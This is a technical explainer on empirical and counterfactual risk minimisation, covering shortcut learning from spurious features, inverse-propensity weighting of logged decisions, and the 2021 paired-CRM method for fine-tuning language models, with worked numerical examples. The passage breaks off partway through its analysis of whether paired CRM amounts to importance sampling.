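# Empirical and Counterfactual Risk Minimisation: Weighting Each Training Example to Remove Shortcuts

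## How training on average loss produces shortcuts

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual principle for training a predictive model, selects the available model with the lowest average error on the training examples, counting each example equally. Least-squares regression is a special case, and most neural networks are trained this way. The resulting models often learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Two different methods, both called counterfactual risk minimisation (CRM), replace the plain average with a weighted one. Logged-data CRM, from 2015, learns a decision rule from records of past decisions. Paired CRM, proposed for language models in 2021, weights each example by comparing the model's confidence on the example with its confidence on an altered version.

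### Expected and empirical risk

A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how far the prediction $f(x)$ of a model $f$ lies from the correct label $y$. The simplest loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Neural networks usually train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The expected risk of $f$ is its average loss over the whole distribution $P$ that the examples come from:

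$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute this number, because $P$ is unknown. What the trainer has is a set of $n$ examples, and the average loss on those is the empirical risk:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

ERM picks the $f$ with the smallest average loss on the training examples, which is meant to make its expected loss small as well. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a theory of when this works in the late 1960s. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) sets out the assumptions: a source draws inputs independently from one fixed distribution, a "supervisor" labels them by a fixed rule, and the learning machine chooses from a given set of functions.

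If the trainer chooses a function $f$ before seeing the data, each training loss is an independent draw with mean $R(f)$, so by the law of large numbers the average converges to $R(f)$ as $n$ grows. But in training, the trainer picks $f$ after seeing the losses, and with many functions to choose from, tends to pick one whose loss on this particular sample is low by chance. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore required the gap between the average training loss and $R(f)$ to shrink for all functions in the set at once. They proved that this condition, uniform convergence, is necessary and sufficient for ERM to approach the lowest risk the set allows. Vapnik (1999) concludes in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that any analysis of ERM has to be a worst-case analysis, since whether the condition holds depends on the function with the largest gap.

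The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the set of functions is. The measure of flexibility is the VC dimension $h$, the largest number of points that the functions can sort into two classes in every possible way. For linear rules on $d$ features it is $d + 1$. Vapnik's 1991 paper gives a bound for two-class problems that holds with probability at least $1-\eta$ for every function in the set simultaneously:

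$$\text{true error} < \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h) + 1) - \ln \eta}{n}}$$

A linear rule over 100 word counts has $h = 101$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and 100,000 training reviews, the last term is about 0.09, so a training error of 5% limits the true error to about 14%. With 1,000 reviews, the term is about 0.64 and the bound is nearly useless.

"True error" here means error on further independent draws from the same distribution $P$. The theorem does not bound the error under any other distribution. By this measure, two functions with the same risk under $P$ are equally good, whatever features they use.

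### How a name becomes a shortcut

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a classifier with one coefficient per word on sentences from film reviews. The words with large positive coefficients included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also the name "spielberg", which is not a judgement on a film. Likewise, "seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger negative coefficient than "failure".

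Suppose 100 training reviews mention Spielberg and are otherwise worded so blandly that the text doesn't reveal the reviewer's opinion. Ninety of them are positive, while bland reviews in general split evenly. A model that ignores the name gives each review a 0.5 probability of being positive, so its log loss is 0.69 on every review. A model that uses the name gives each review a 0.9 probability of being positive. Its loss is 0.11 on the ninety positive reviews and 2.30 on the ten negative ones, for an average of 0.33. ERM selects the model that uses the shortcut because its average loss is about half as large, even though its loss on the ten negative reviews is more than three times as large.

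This is a success by the standard of the previous section's theorem, because a fresh sample from the same source will again be nine-tenths positive. Wang and Culotta point out that relying on the word "Spielberg" leads to errors when Spielberg makes a bad film. The word is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions that matter. The reviewer's evaluative words are the core feature, the one that determines the label in every setting of interest.

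Training often settles on a shortcut even when the core feature is also present. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, gives three reasons. The training objective contains only inputs and labels, so nothing in it rules a shortcut out. The shortcut is also often simpler to learn, and the core feature is often noisier.

An experiment on biographies in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about noise. The researchers trained classifiers to tell two professions apart. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, and the researchers reversed the association at test time. With ERM, accuracy averaged 58.4% on five pairs of very different professions, such as rapper and nurse, and 28.3% on five pairs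 of similar ones, such as physician and nurse. The second figure is well below chance, so task difficulty alone cannot explain it; the classifiers were following gender. Results varied a good deal within each set of five, though, and Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that similarity is only part of the explanation.

A model can learn a shortcut from very few examples. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews, with a "good" actor always in positive reviews and a "bad" actor always in negative ones, and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the sentiment. When names appeared in only 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, putting the "bad" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84.09% to 54.30%, and putting the "good" actor into negative reviews cut it from 69.91% to 33.43%. When names appeared in 1% of training reviews,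 the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even a name that matched the label only four times in five lowered accuracy by about four points when it appeared in 0.1% of training reviews.

These models are small by current standards, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that scaling and naive fine-tuning do not easily remove shortcuts, since a feature that lowers the average loss lowers it for a large model too. The problem also extends beyond classifiers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents learn to call a tool in response to an incidental cue, whether or not the task needs the tool.

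### Confounding

Many shortcuts come from confounding, which means that a common cause makes two things occur together although neither causes the other. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that detects a diagnosis from clinical notes collected at several hospitals. One hospital specialises in the condition, so many of its patients have it, and its doctors begin every note with the same stock text. The stock text therefore predicts the diagnosis in the pooled data, but it is useless within any single hospital and misleads the classifier at a new one.

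In such cases, $P(Y \mid X)$ can differ from $P(Y \mid do(X))$. The first is the probability of $Y$ among cases where we observe $X$. The second, in notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of $Y$ after someone sets $X$, overriding whatever normally produces it. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* illustrates the difference with stained fingers and lung cancer. Stained fingers are a sign of smoking, so $P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{stained})$ is high. Scrubbing the fingers clean doesn't change anyone's risk, so $P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{stained}))$ is the same as $P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{clean}))$.

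A model that minimises expected log loss converges on the observational distribution $P(Y \mid X)$, which is the best possible predictor as long as the data distribution does not change. Pasting the stock text into a healthy patient's file raises the model's estimated probability of illness, even though the text does not make the patient ill.

How someone assembles a dataset can have the same effect, even without a common cause. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, then genre predicts the score within the dataset but may not predict it elsewhere.

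### Counterfactual pairs

One way to find out what a model relies on is to change one thing in an example and see how the output changes. A counterfactual pair is an example and a copy altered in one respect. There are two kinds of alteration.

A label-changing edit is a small alteration that should change the correct label. In Wang and Culotta's *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), "Terrible movie" becomes "Fantastic movie". The word "movie" is correlated with low ratings in their data, and their original classifier gave it a negative coefficient. In the pair, however, "movie" appears once with each label, so the difference in label must come from the word that changed. A classifier that relies only on what the two versions share will get one of them wrong.

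A label-preserving edit changes a suspected shortcut and should leave the correct label unchanged. Veitch and colleagues give the example of changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food". The sentiment stays the same, so the prediction should not depend on the cuisine.

Veitch and colleagues turned the requirement behind label-preserving edits into a definition. Let $Z$ be the attribute that should have no influence, such as the type of cuisine, and let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed had $Z$ taken the value $z$ with all else unchanged. Counterfactual invariance to $Z$ means that switching $Z$ from any value to any other leaves the output of the predictor $f$ unchanged:

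$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

apart from cases of probability zero. The condition concerns each text and its altered twin, and real data usually contain only one of the two. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived consequences that ordinary data can reveal, and these depend on the direction of causation. Where the label shapes the text, as a reviewer's star rating does, the outputs of an invariant predictor must be statistically independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. Where the text shapes the label, as with readers' votes on whether a review is helpful, and the association comes from confounding, the outputs must be independent of $Z$ altogether. Passing either check does not prove invariance. In one of their experiments, a penalty that enforced the wrong condition made the model more sensitive to edits.

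Invariance is also not always desirable. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers then find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment discards that information, even if it would have been useful in every setting. Joshi and colleagues argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) that language tasks more often involve mixed cases like this, where the label depends on the feature in addition to any accidental correlation. Statistics alone cannot distinguish these cases, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which edits preserve the label. In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with a label that does not change when the feature does, and that a label can be sensitive to a feature with which it is uncorrelated.

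Feder and colleagues note that the editing can create a new shortcut, because an annotator who has to rewrite sentences without negation may repeatedly use some other phrasing.

### Groups, tests and weights

An ordinary test set is a random sample from the same distribution as the training data. Testing on it, called in-distribution testing, cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Geirhos and colleagues, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), describe a network that learned to separate pictures of stars and moons by their position in the frame. Only out-of-distribution testing, on data that differ systematically from the training data, can distinguish that rule from one based on shape. Grunenwald and colleagues planted in book reviews a token that usually agreed with the label in training. ERM's accuracy was 0.814 in distribution, but 0.117 when the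 token always disagreed with the label.

A finer tool is to split the test data into groups, where a group consists of the examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut. Two labels and two actors' names make four groups. The results of Eshuijs and colleagues then look like this:

| Review | "Good" actor's name | "Bad" actor's name |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.78% | 54.30% |
| Negative | 33.43% | 87.41% |

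In training, the names appeared only in the two groups where they matched the label. On named reviews with the same make-up, the model would average 92.1% accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 33.43%. Worst-group accuracy has become a standard measure of reliance on a shortcut, but researchers can compute it only for a shortcut that someone has already thought of and labelled.

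Groups also suggest a remedy. The name lowered the average loss in the Spielberg case because ninety reviews outvoted ten, and the trainer is free to change the votes. An importance weight is a factor on an example's loss that makes data from one distribution $P$ stand in for another distribution $Q$:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[w(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)] = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

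The equality holds because the $P$ in the denominator cancels the $P$ in the average. It requires every kind of example that occurs under $Q$ to also occur under $P$, because weighting cannot add missing examples.

Suppose $Q$ is a world in which half of the bland reviews that mention Spielberg are positive. Each of the ninety positive reviews then gets a weight of 5/9 and each of the ten negative ones a weight of 5, so the weights in each group add up to 50. The best prediction from the name alone is now a probability of one half that the review is positive, and using the name no longer lowers the loss.

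That calculation assumes that the trainer knows the shortcut and can choose $Q$ beforehand. It also assumes that the model can adjust only the probability it attaches to the name, whereas a large network can fit all hundred reviews whatever their weights. Paired CRM doesn't need a known $Q$ and recomputes its weights from the model's behaviour during training. If a shortcut arises because some examples outweigh others, can reweighting the examples remove it from a network?

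## The original counterfactual risk minimisation, for records of past decisions

The first method called counterfactual risk minimisation also reweights examples, but for a different purpose. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) introduced it to improve systems such as search engines and ad servers by learning from records of their past actions. Each record contains a context $x$ (such as the user and the query), the system's action $a$, the probability $p$ with which the system chose it, and the resulting loss $\delta$.

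These records are incomplete, because nobody knows how the user would have reacted to a different action. They are also biased, because the actions the old system favoured appear most often. A company can avoid both problems by running each candidate system on live users, but it must then collect new data for every candidate. Logged-data CRM uses the old records to compare any number of candidates.

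"Counterfactual" here refers to an action that the system did not take. This usage follows *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which used causal inference to predict how changes to Bing's ad placement system would affect its performance.

### The inverse-propensity estimator

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ in each context. The policy that produced the records is the logging policy, $\pi_0$. The risk of a new policy is its expected loss, which we can rewrite by multiplying and dividing by $\pi_0$:

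$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\delta(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\delta(x,a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn from the logging policy, and the log is a sample of exactly those. This gives the inverse-propensity estimator, named after the propensity $p_i = \pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)$ in its denominator:

$$\hat{R}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

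The ratio is an importance weight.

Suppose a help page shows answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and users respond with a thumbs-up (loss 0) or a thumbs-down (loss 1). Half of users dislike A and a fifth dislike B. In a typical log of 1,000 visits, A appears 900 times and gets 450 thumbs-down, and B appears 100 times and gets 20. To estimate the risk of always showing B, we give the A records a weight of 0 and the B records a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$. The estimate is $20 \times 10 / 1000 = 0.2$, which is the true risk of B. For a policy that shows each answer half the time, the weights are $0.5/0.9$ for A and $0.5/0.1$ for B, and the estimate is 0.35, which is also correct.

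Real logs will not match these proportions exactly. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible logs equals the true risk, but its variance can be high. For the always-B policy, a single record contributes 10 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise, so the estimate from 1,000 records has a standard error of 0.044, compared with 0.013 from showing B to 1,000 live users. If the old system had shown B only 1% of the time, the log would contain about ten showings of B, each thumbs-down would move the estimate by 0.1, and the standard error would be 0.14. If the old system had never shown B, the policy's risk could not be estimated from the log, however many records it contained.

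### Clipping and the variance penalty

A standard remedy is to clip the weights at some maximum $M$:

$$\hat{R}^M(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\,\min\left\{M,\ \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\right\}$$

Clipping lowers the variance but introduces a bias. To control the direction of the bias, Swaminathan and Joachims first shift and scale the losses to run from −1 (best) to 0 (worst). Since no loss is then positive, reducing a weight can only raise the estimated risk, so the bias is pessimistic. On the help page, a thumbs-up now counts −1 and a thumbs-down 0, so the true risk of always showing B is −0.8. With $M = 5$ the estimate would be about −0.4, which makes B look worse than it is.

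Clipping alone still leaves some policies with much noisier estimates than others. A policy close to the logging policy has weights near 1, while a policy that favours rarely logged actions has a few very large weights. As in ERM, picking the lowest estimate favours those that are low by luck, and the noisiest estimates offer the most luck. Swaminathan and Joachims proved a bound that accounts for this. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, every policy in the set satisfies

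$$R(\pi) \le \hat{R}^M(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{18\,\hat{V}(\pi)\,Q}{n}} + \frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1}$$

for $n \ge 16$. Here $\hat{V}(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the clipped, weighted losses. $Q$ grows with the logarithm of the number of policies needed to approximate the whole set closely, so it plays the part that the VC dimension plays in Vapnik's bound. In Vapnik's bound, functions with the same training error get the same guarantee. Here the middle term differs from policy to policy, and the learner can compute the variance in it from the log.

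The learner therefore minimises the estimated risk plus a penalty on its variability:

$$\hat{R}^M(\pi) + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\hat{V}(\pi)}{n}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ replaces the bound's very conservative factors, and the trainer tunes it on held-out records. On the help page with 1,000 records, no clipping and $\lambda = 1$, always showing A scores −0.48 and always showing B scores −0.71, so the learner chooses B, which has the lower score. With 40 records in the same proportions, the scores are −0.41 for A and −0.37 for B, so the learner stays with the familiar answer A.

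Because of this objective, Swaminathan and Joachims named counterfactual risk minimisation by analogy with structural risk minimisation, an earlier principle of Vapnik's that selects the function with the lowest upper bound on its true risk.

### POEM and the multi-label experiment

Their algorithm, Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models (POEM), applies this objective to policies of the form $\pi_w(a \mid x) \propto \exp(w \cdot \phi(x,a))$, where $\phi$ lists features of the context and action and $w$ holds the learned coefficients. Stochastic gradient descent updates $w$ from a few records at a time, so it needs an objective that is a sum over records. The square root of the variance in this objective can't be written as such a sum. At the start of each pass through the data, POEM replaces the square root with an upper bound that can, then takes gradient steps on the new objective.

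To test POEM, Swaminathan and Joachims turned four ordinary labelled datasets into logs. Each item in these datasets can carry several labels at once, out of a possible 4 to 22, and an action is a complete guess at an item's labels. They trained a simple classifier on 5% of the data to serve as the logging policy, and drew four guesses from it for each training item. The learner saw how many labels each guess got wrong, but not which ones. These are the average numbers of wrong labels per test item over ten runs, for the versions that optimise over the full log at each step:

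| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Clipped estimator, no penalty | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Classifier trained on all the true labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

POEM beat the unpenalised version by a statistically significant margin on every dataset, but the size of the margin varied a lot. On TMC the penalty accounted for about half of the improvement over the logging policy, whereas on LYRL nearly all of it came from the weighting. The penalty mattered more on Scene with stochastic gradient descent, where the unpenalised version's loss was 1.519 and POEM's was 1.143.

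A longer version of the paper, *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), adds a pilot at Bloomberg. The task was to pick the best answer to a query, or none, and the training log had about 4,000 records of thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. POEM improved feedback by over 30% relative to the existing system, while the version without the penalty worsened it by 3.5%. Both figures are inverse-propensity estimates from about 500 test records, not results from live use.

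### Avoiding the log

Adding a constant to every loss doesn't affect which model ordinary ERM selects, because it changes every model's average loss by the same amount. With the inverse-propensity estimator, it can affect which policy is selected. Swaminathan and Joachims had already noticed that if losses are positive, a policy that gives zero probability to every logged action gets an estimated risk of zero, with zero variance. This was another reason for shifting the losses to between −1 and 0.

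Later in 2015, Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, showed that the shift reverses the fault. Suppose the help page can tell all 1,000 visitors apart. With losses of 0 and 1, a policy that gives each visitor the answer the log did not show them has an estimated risk of 0, however good or bad those answers are. With losses of −1 and 0, a policy that repeats the logged answer for each visitor has an estimated risk of −1.3, because each of the 450 thumbs-up for A has a weight of $1/0.9$ and each of the 80 for B has a weight of 10. No policy can have a true risk below −1, and always showing B, which is the better policy, has an estimated risk of only −0.8.

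They called this propensity overfitting, since the learner lowers its estimate by manipulating the weights and not by finding actions with low losses. A symptom gives it away. For any policy fixed in advance, the weights average 1 in expectation. They average exactly 1 for the always-B policy in this log, but 2 for the policy that repeats the log and 0 for the one that avoids it. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

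$$\hat{R}_{SN}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i\,\pi(a_i \mid x_i)/p_i}{\sum_i \pi(a_i \mid x_i)/p_i}$$

The repeating policy now scores $-1.3/2 = -0.65$, and always showing B scores best, at −0.8. The estimate is a weighted average of observed losses, so it stays within their range, and adding a constant to every loss shifts it by the same constant. It is slightly biased in small samples but converges to the true risk as the log grows. Ordinary overfitting remains possible, because a policy that repeats the logged answer only where it earned a thumbs-up, and switches it everywhere else, would score a perfect −1.

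The fault was severe in practice. On TMC with positive losses, the weights of POEM's learned policy averaged 0.000, and it got 17.3 of 22 labels wrong, worse than random guessing. With negative losses, the weights averaged 2.8 and the error was 2.152. Norm-POEM, which uses the self-normalised estimator, had average weights of 0.94 and an error of about 2.07 whether losses were positive or negative. It also had lower error than POEM on the other three datasets, such as 3.876 compared with 4.520 on Yeast. The variance penalty was still useful, because without it the error on TMC rose to 3.609.

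### Later versions

*Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Faury, Tanielian and colleagues, 2019) minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the log that stay within a set distance of equal weights. When distance is measured by the chi-square divergence and the limit is small enough, this is exactly equivalent to using POEM's variance penalty. When it is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the method gives exponentially more weight to records with high weighted losses. A version that adjusts this emphasis during training beat POEM on three of four datasets.

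A Bayesian version penalises the distance between the new policy's coefficients and the logging policy's. London and Sandler (2018) tested this version in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* and found no significant difference from POEM on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, their best variant chose the correct class with probability 0.61, compared with 0.33 for POEM and 0.38 for the logging policy.

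Learning from logs remains an active field. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) uses CRM as another name for the whole problem of learning a policy from logged decisions, and *Non-Linear Counterfactual Aggregate Optimization* (2025) calls inverse-propensity scoring the "go-to method" for counterfactual estimation. One drawback of the original penalty is that computing the variance takes a pass over all the data, as *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. The pessimism behind the penalty continues in recent work, described in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), that ranks policies by a lower confidence bound on their value.

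### What paired CRM inherits

*Counterfactual Adversarial Learning with Representation Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced paired CRM, which also multiplies each loss by a ratio of two probabilities and clips that ratio. The paper discusses the risk of high variance when the denominator is small, but does not add a variance penalty.

In logged-data CRM, the denominator of the ratio is the old system's recorded probability of taking the action, and the proof that the estimator is unbiased depends on that record. London and Sandler considered replacing missing propensities with learned ones but could offer no formal guarantee without further assumptions about the logging policy. In paired CRM, the model being trained estimates both probabilities. The weights also have no missing outcomes to make up for, because a labelled training example lets the trainer compute the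 loss of any prediction, whereas a log lacks the results of untaken actions.

Logged-data CRM also doesn't remove shortcuts. Its weights correct for how the old system chose actions, but they leave the distribution of contexts unchanged. If a cue in the context predicts which answer users will like, but only among the users in the log, a policy that relies on the cue will still score well.

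## The 2021 method that weights each example by its counterfactual

Wang and colleagues designed paired CRM as the last stage of a procedure they named Counterfactual Adversarial Training (CAT). It applies to fine-tuning, in which a language model already trained on a large body of general text is trained further on labelled examples of one task. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three classification tasks: sorting questions into ten topics (Yahoo! Answers), sorting film reviews into positive and negative (IMDB), and deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (SNLI). They also fine-tuned the models to find the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD). CAT beat ordinary fine-tuning in most of their comparisons.

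In the motivating case, which resembles the Spielberg example, a classifier treats a person's name as a sentiment word because the name appears mostly in reviews of one kind. Earlier methods relied on people to write counterfactual examples or suited only one kind of task. CAT instead creates altered versions of the examples inside the network.

### Mixing an example with a random partner

Training starts with a warm-up of plain ERM, which lasts one pass through the data in the classification tasks and 300 to 1,000 steps in question answering. The weights will depend on the model's confidence, so the model needs to learn some of the task first.

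From then on, CAT draws a random partner from the training data for each example. A text passes through the network as a list of vectors, called hidden representations, which each layer transforms in turn. CAT runs both texts up to a certain layer, averages their representations there, and lets the remaining layers process the average. If $h$ is the original's representation at that layer and $h'$ is the partner's, the mixed version is

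$$\tilde{h} = (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,h'$$

The mixture is the original when $\lambda = 0$ and the partner when $\lambda = 1$. CAT mixes vectors because they can be averaged, whereas no word lies halfway between "terrible" and "fantastic". In the smaller, twelve-layer BERT model, CAT mixes at layer 8, 9 or 10, chosen at random for each batch, because those layers gave the best accuracy in a trial on Yahoo! Answers. The network ignores any part of the partner's text that runs past the end of the original.

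The idea adapts mixup, an older technique for enlarging a training set. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes mixup as averaging two examples, averaging their labels in the same proportions, and training on the result. CAT gives the mixed version no label, and it affects training only through the weight on the original example.

The coefficient $\lambda$ starts as a random draw. For the classification tasks, Wang and colleagues drew it from Beta(0.3, 0.3), a U-shaped distribution that puts about 57% of draws within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. Most mixed versions therefore start as a near copy of either the original or the partner, and half of all mixed versions start with more of the partner than of the original.

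### Adjusting the mixture

CAT next adjusts $\lambda$ by a few steps of gradient ascent, three in the classification tasks and one in question answering. The aim is to imitate a label-changing edit, by finding a mixed version that stays close to the original but changes the label. The objective to maximise has three terms:

$$-\|\lambda\| + \gamma\,\ell(f(\tilde{h}), y) + \eta\,\Phi(f(\tilde{h}))$$

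Here $f(\tilde{h})$ is the model's output for the mixed version, $y$ is the original's label, and $\Phi$ returns the highest class probability. The first term rewards staying close to the original. The second is the model's loss on the mixed version, computed against $y$, so it rewards a change of prediction. The third rewards confidence in the class the model predicts for the mixed version. In all the experiments with listed settings, $\gamma$ was 10 and $\eta$ was 20.

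The label that changes is the model's prediction, not the correct label. A reader can confirm that changing "Terrible movie" to "Fantastic movie" changes the correct label, but nobody can read a blend of two vectors, and the blend may have no correct label.

The second and third terms also partly cancel. Take a task with two classes, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the original's label on the mixed version. With log loss, the two terms add up as follows:

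| $p$ | Second term | Third term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 14.0 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 18.0 | 41.0 |

The sum is largest when the prediction flips, as intended, but it is smallest at $p = 0.5$. Gradient ascent increases the sum from wherever it starts, so a mixture that starts at 0.7 moves towards 0.9, back to the original label, and one that starts at 0.3 moves towards 0.1. Unless a step is large enough to cross the minimum, the adjustment strengthens whichever label the random draw produced. The minimum is at $\gamma/\eta$, and Wang and colleagues kept $\eta$ at twice $\gamma$ throughout their search for good settings, so it stayed at 0.5.

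### The weight

The model has now processed two versions of each example. Let $c$ be its highest class probability on the original and $\tilde{c}$ its highest class probability on the mixed version. The weight on the original's loss is the ratio $c/\tilde{c}$, and CRM minimises

$$\hat{R}_c(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B\!\left(\frac{c_i}{\tilde{c}_i}\right)\ell(f(h_i), y_i)$$

where $B$ clips the ratio to lie between a lower limit $A_1$ and an upper limit $A_2$.

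Suppose a batch contains two examples, and the model classifies both originals correctly. On the first, its confidence is 0.95 on the original and 0.50 on the mixed version, which gives a weight of 1.90. On the second, its confidence is 0.60 on the original and 0.80 on the mixed version, which gives a weight of 0.75. The log losses are 0.051 and 0.511, which average 0.281. After weighting, they are 0.097 and 0.383, which average 0.240. Compared with ERM, the weighting shifts influence from the higher-loss example to the lower-loss one.

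The two weights average 1.325. The importance weights in logged-data CRM average 1 in expectation for any policy chosen in advance, but the average of $c/\tilde{c}$ need not be 1. When originals tend to get higher confidence than mixtures, the weights also scale up the whole loss, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate.

The highest of $K$ class probabilities is between $1/K$ and 1, so the ratio is always between $1/K$ and $K$. That range is 0.5 to 2 for film reviews, 0.33 to 3 for sentence pairs and 0.1 to 10 for the ten question topics. Wang and colleagues list clipping limits of 0 and 10 for these tasks, so clipping never changes a weight. In question answering, the classes are positions in a text of up to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the ratio can vary much more. Clipping could change the weights there, because the limits were 0.7 and 10, or 0.7 and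 2 for the larger models.

With two classes, the narrow range also limits how far the weights could offset a shortcut, even if they were larger for the right examples. Balancing the ninety positive and ten negative Spielberg reviews took importance weights of 5/9 and 5, so each negative review counted nine times as much as a positive one. Weights between 0.5 and 2 can differ only by a factor of up to four.

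CAT narrows the range further by training on each batch twice, once with CRM and once more with plain ERM. Two small gradient steps on the same examples, one with weight $w$ and one with weight 1, act roughly like a single step with weight $1 + w$. For film reviews this sum runs from 1.5 to 3, so the largest is twice the smallest. Wang and colleagues generally used a learning rate of 0.00002 for the CRM steps and, for the larger training sets, half that rate for the ERM steps, which raises the ratio to 2.5.

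Many weights will also be close to 1. Wang and colleagues point out that when the partner has the same label as the original, the weight is about 1 and CRM does the same as ERM. This approximation is loose, because the model can be more confident about one text than another with the same label. Their training sets contained equal numbers of each class, so a random partner shares the label half the time on IMDB and a third of the time on SNLI. Their plots of the network's representations on SNLI suggest that weights also get close to 1 late in training. The mixed versions gathered near the boundary between classes from epoch 6 to 10, but moved back towards the originals from epoch 12 to 18. A mixed version close to its original will usually get a similar confidence, so the weight has little effect.

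### Is it importance sampling?

Wang and colleagues derive the weight by rewriting the expected risk in the manner of logged-data CRM:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(Y\mid h)}\,[\ell(f(h),y)] = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(Y\mid \tilde{h})}\!\left[\frac{P(y\mid h)}{P(y\mid \tilde{h})}\,\ell(f(h),y)\right]$$

The equation holds as long as every label that is possible given $h$ is also possible given $\tilde{h}$. But both sides are equal for every model $f$, so minimising the right-hand side gives the same model as minimising the ordinary expected risk. If the Spielberg shortcut lowers the ordinary risk, it lowers the right-hand side by the same amount. The equation would also hold if we replaced $P(Y \mid \tilde{h})$ with a coin toss, so it does not depend on $\tilde{h}$ being a counterfactual.

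In the limit of unlimited data, any difference from ERM must therefore come from the two places where the method departs from the equation.

The first is the source of the labels. In the right-hand expression, $y$ comes from the label distribution of the mixed version. Importance sampling requires this. *Optimality in importance sampling* (Llorente and Martino, 2025) defines the estimator for samples drawn from the distribution in the denominator, called the proposal. CAT instead uses the training labels, which belong to the originals. Suppose that 90% of reviews with a certain representation $h$ are positive, and that the mixed version gives each label a probability of one half. If we drew labels from the mixed version, half would be positive with a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and half negative with a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted shares would be 0.9 and 0.1, which match the original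 reviews. With labels from the originals, the weighted totals are 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 for positive reviews and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for negative ones. The best prediction under those weights is a 98.8% probability of a positive review, and recomputing the weights from this prediction would push it even closer to 100%.

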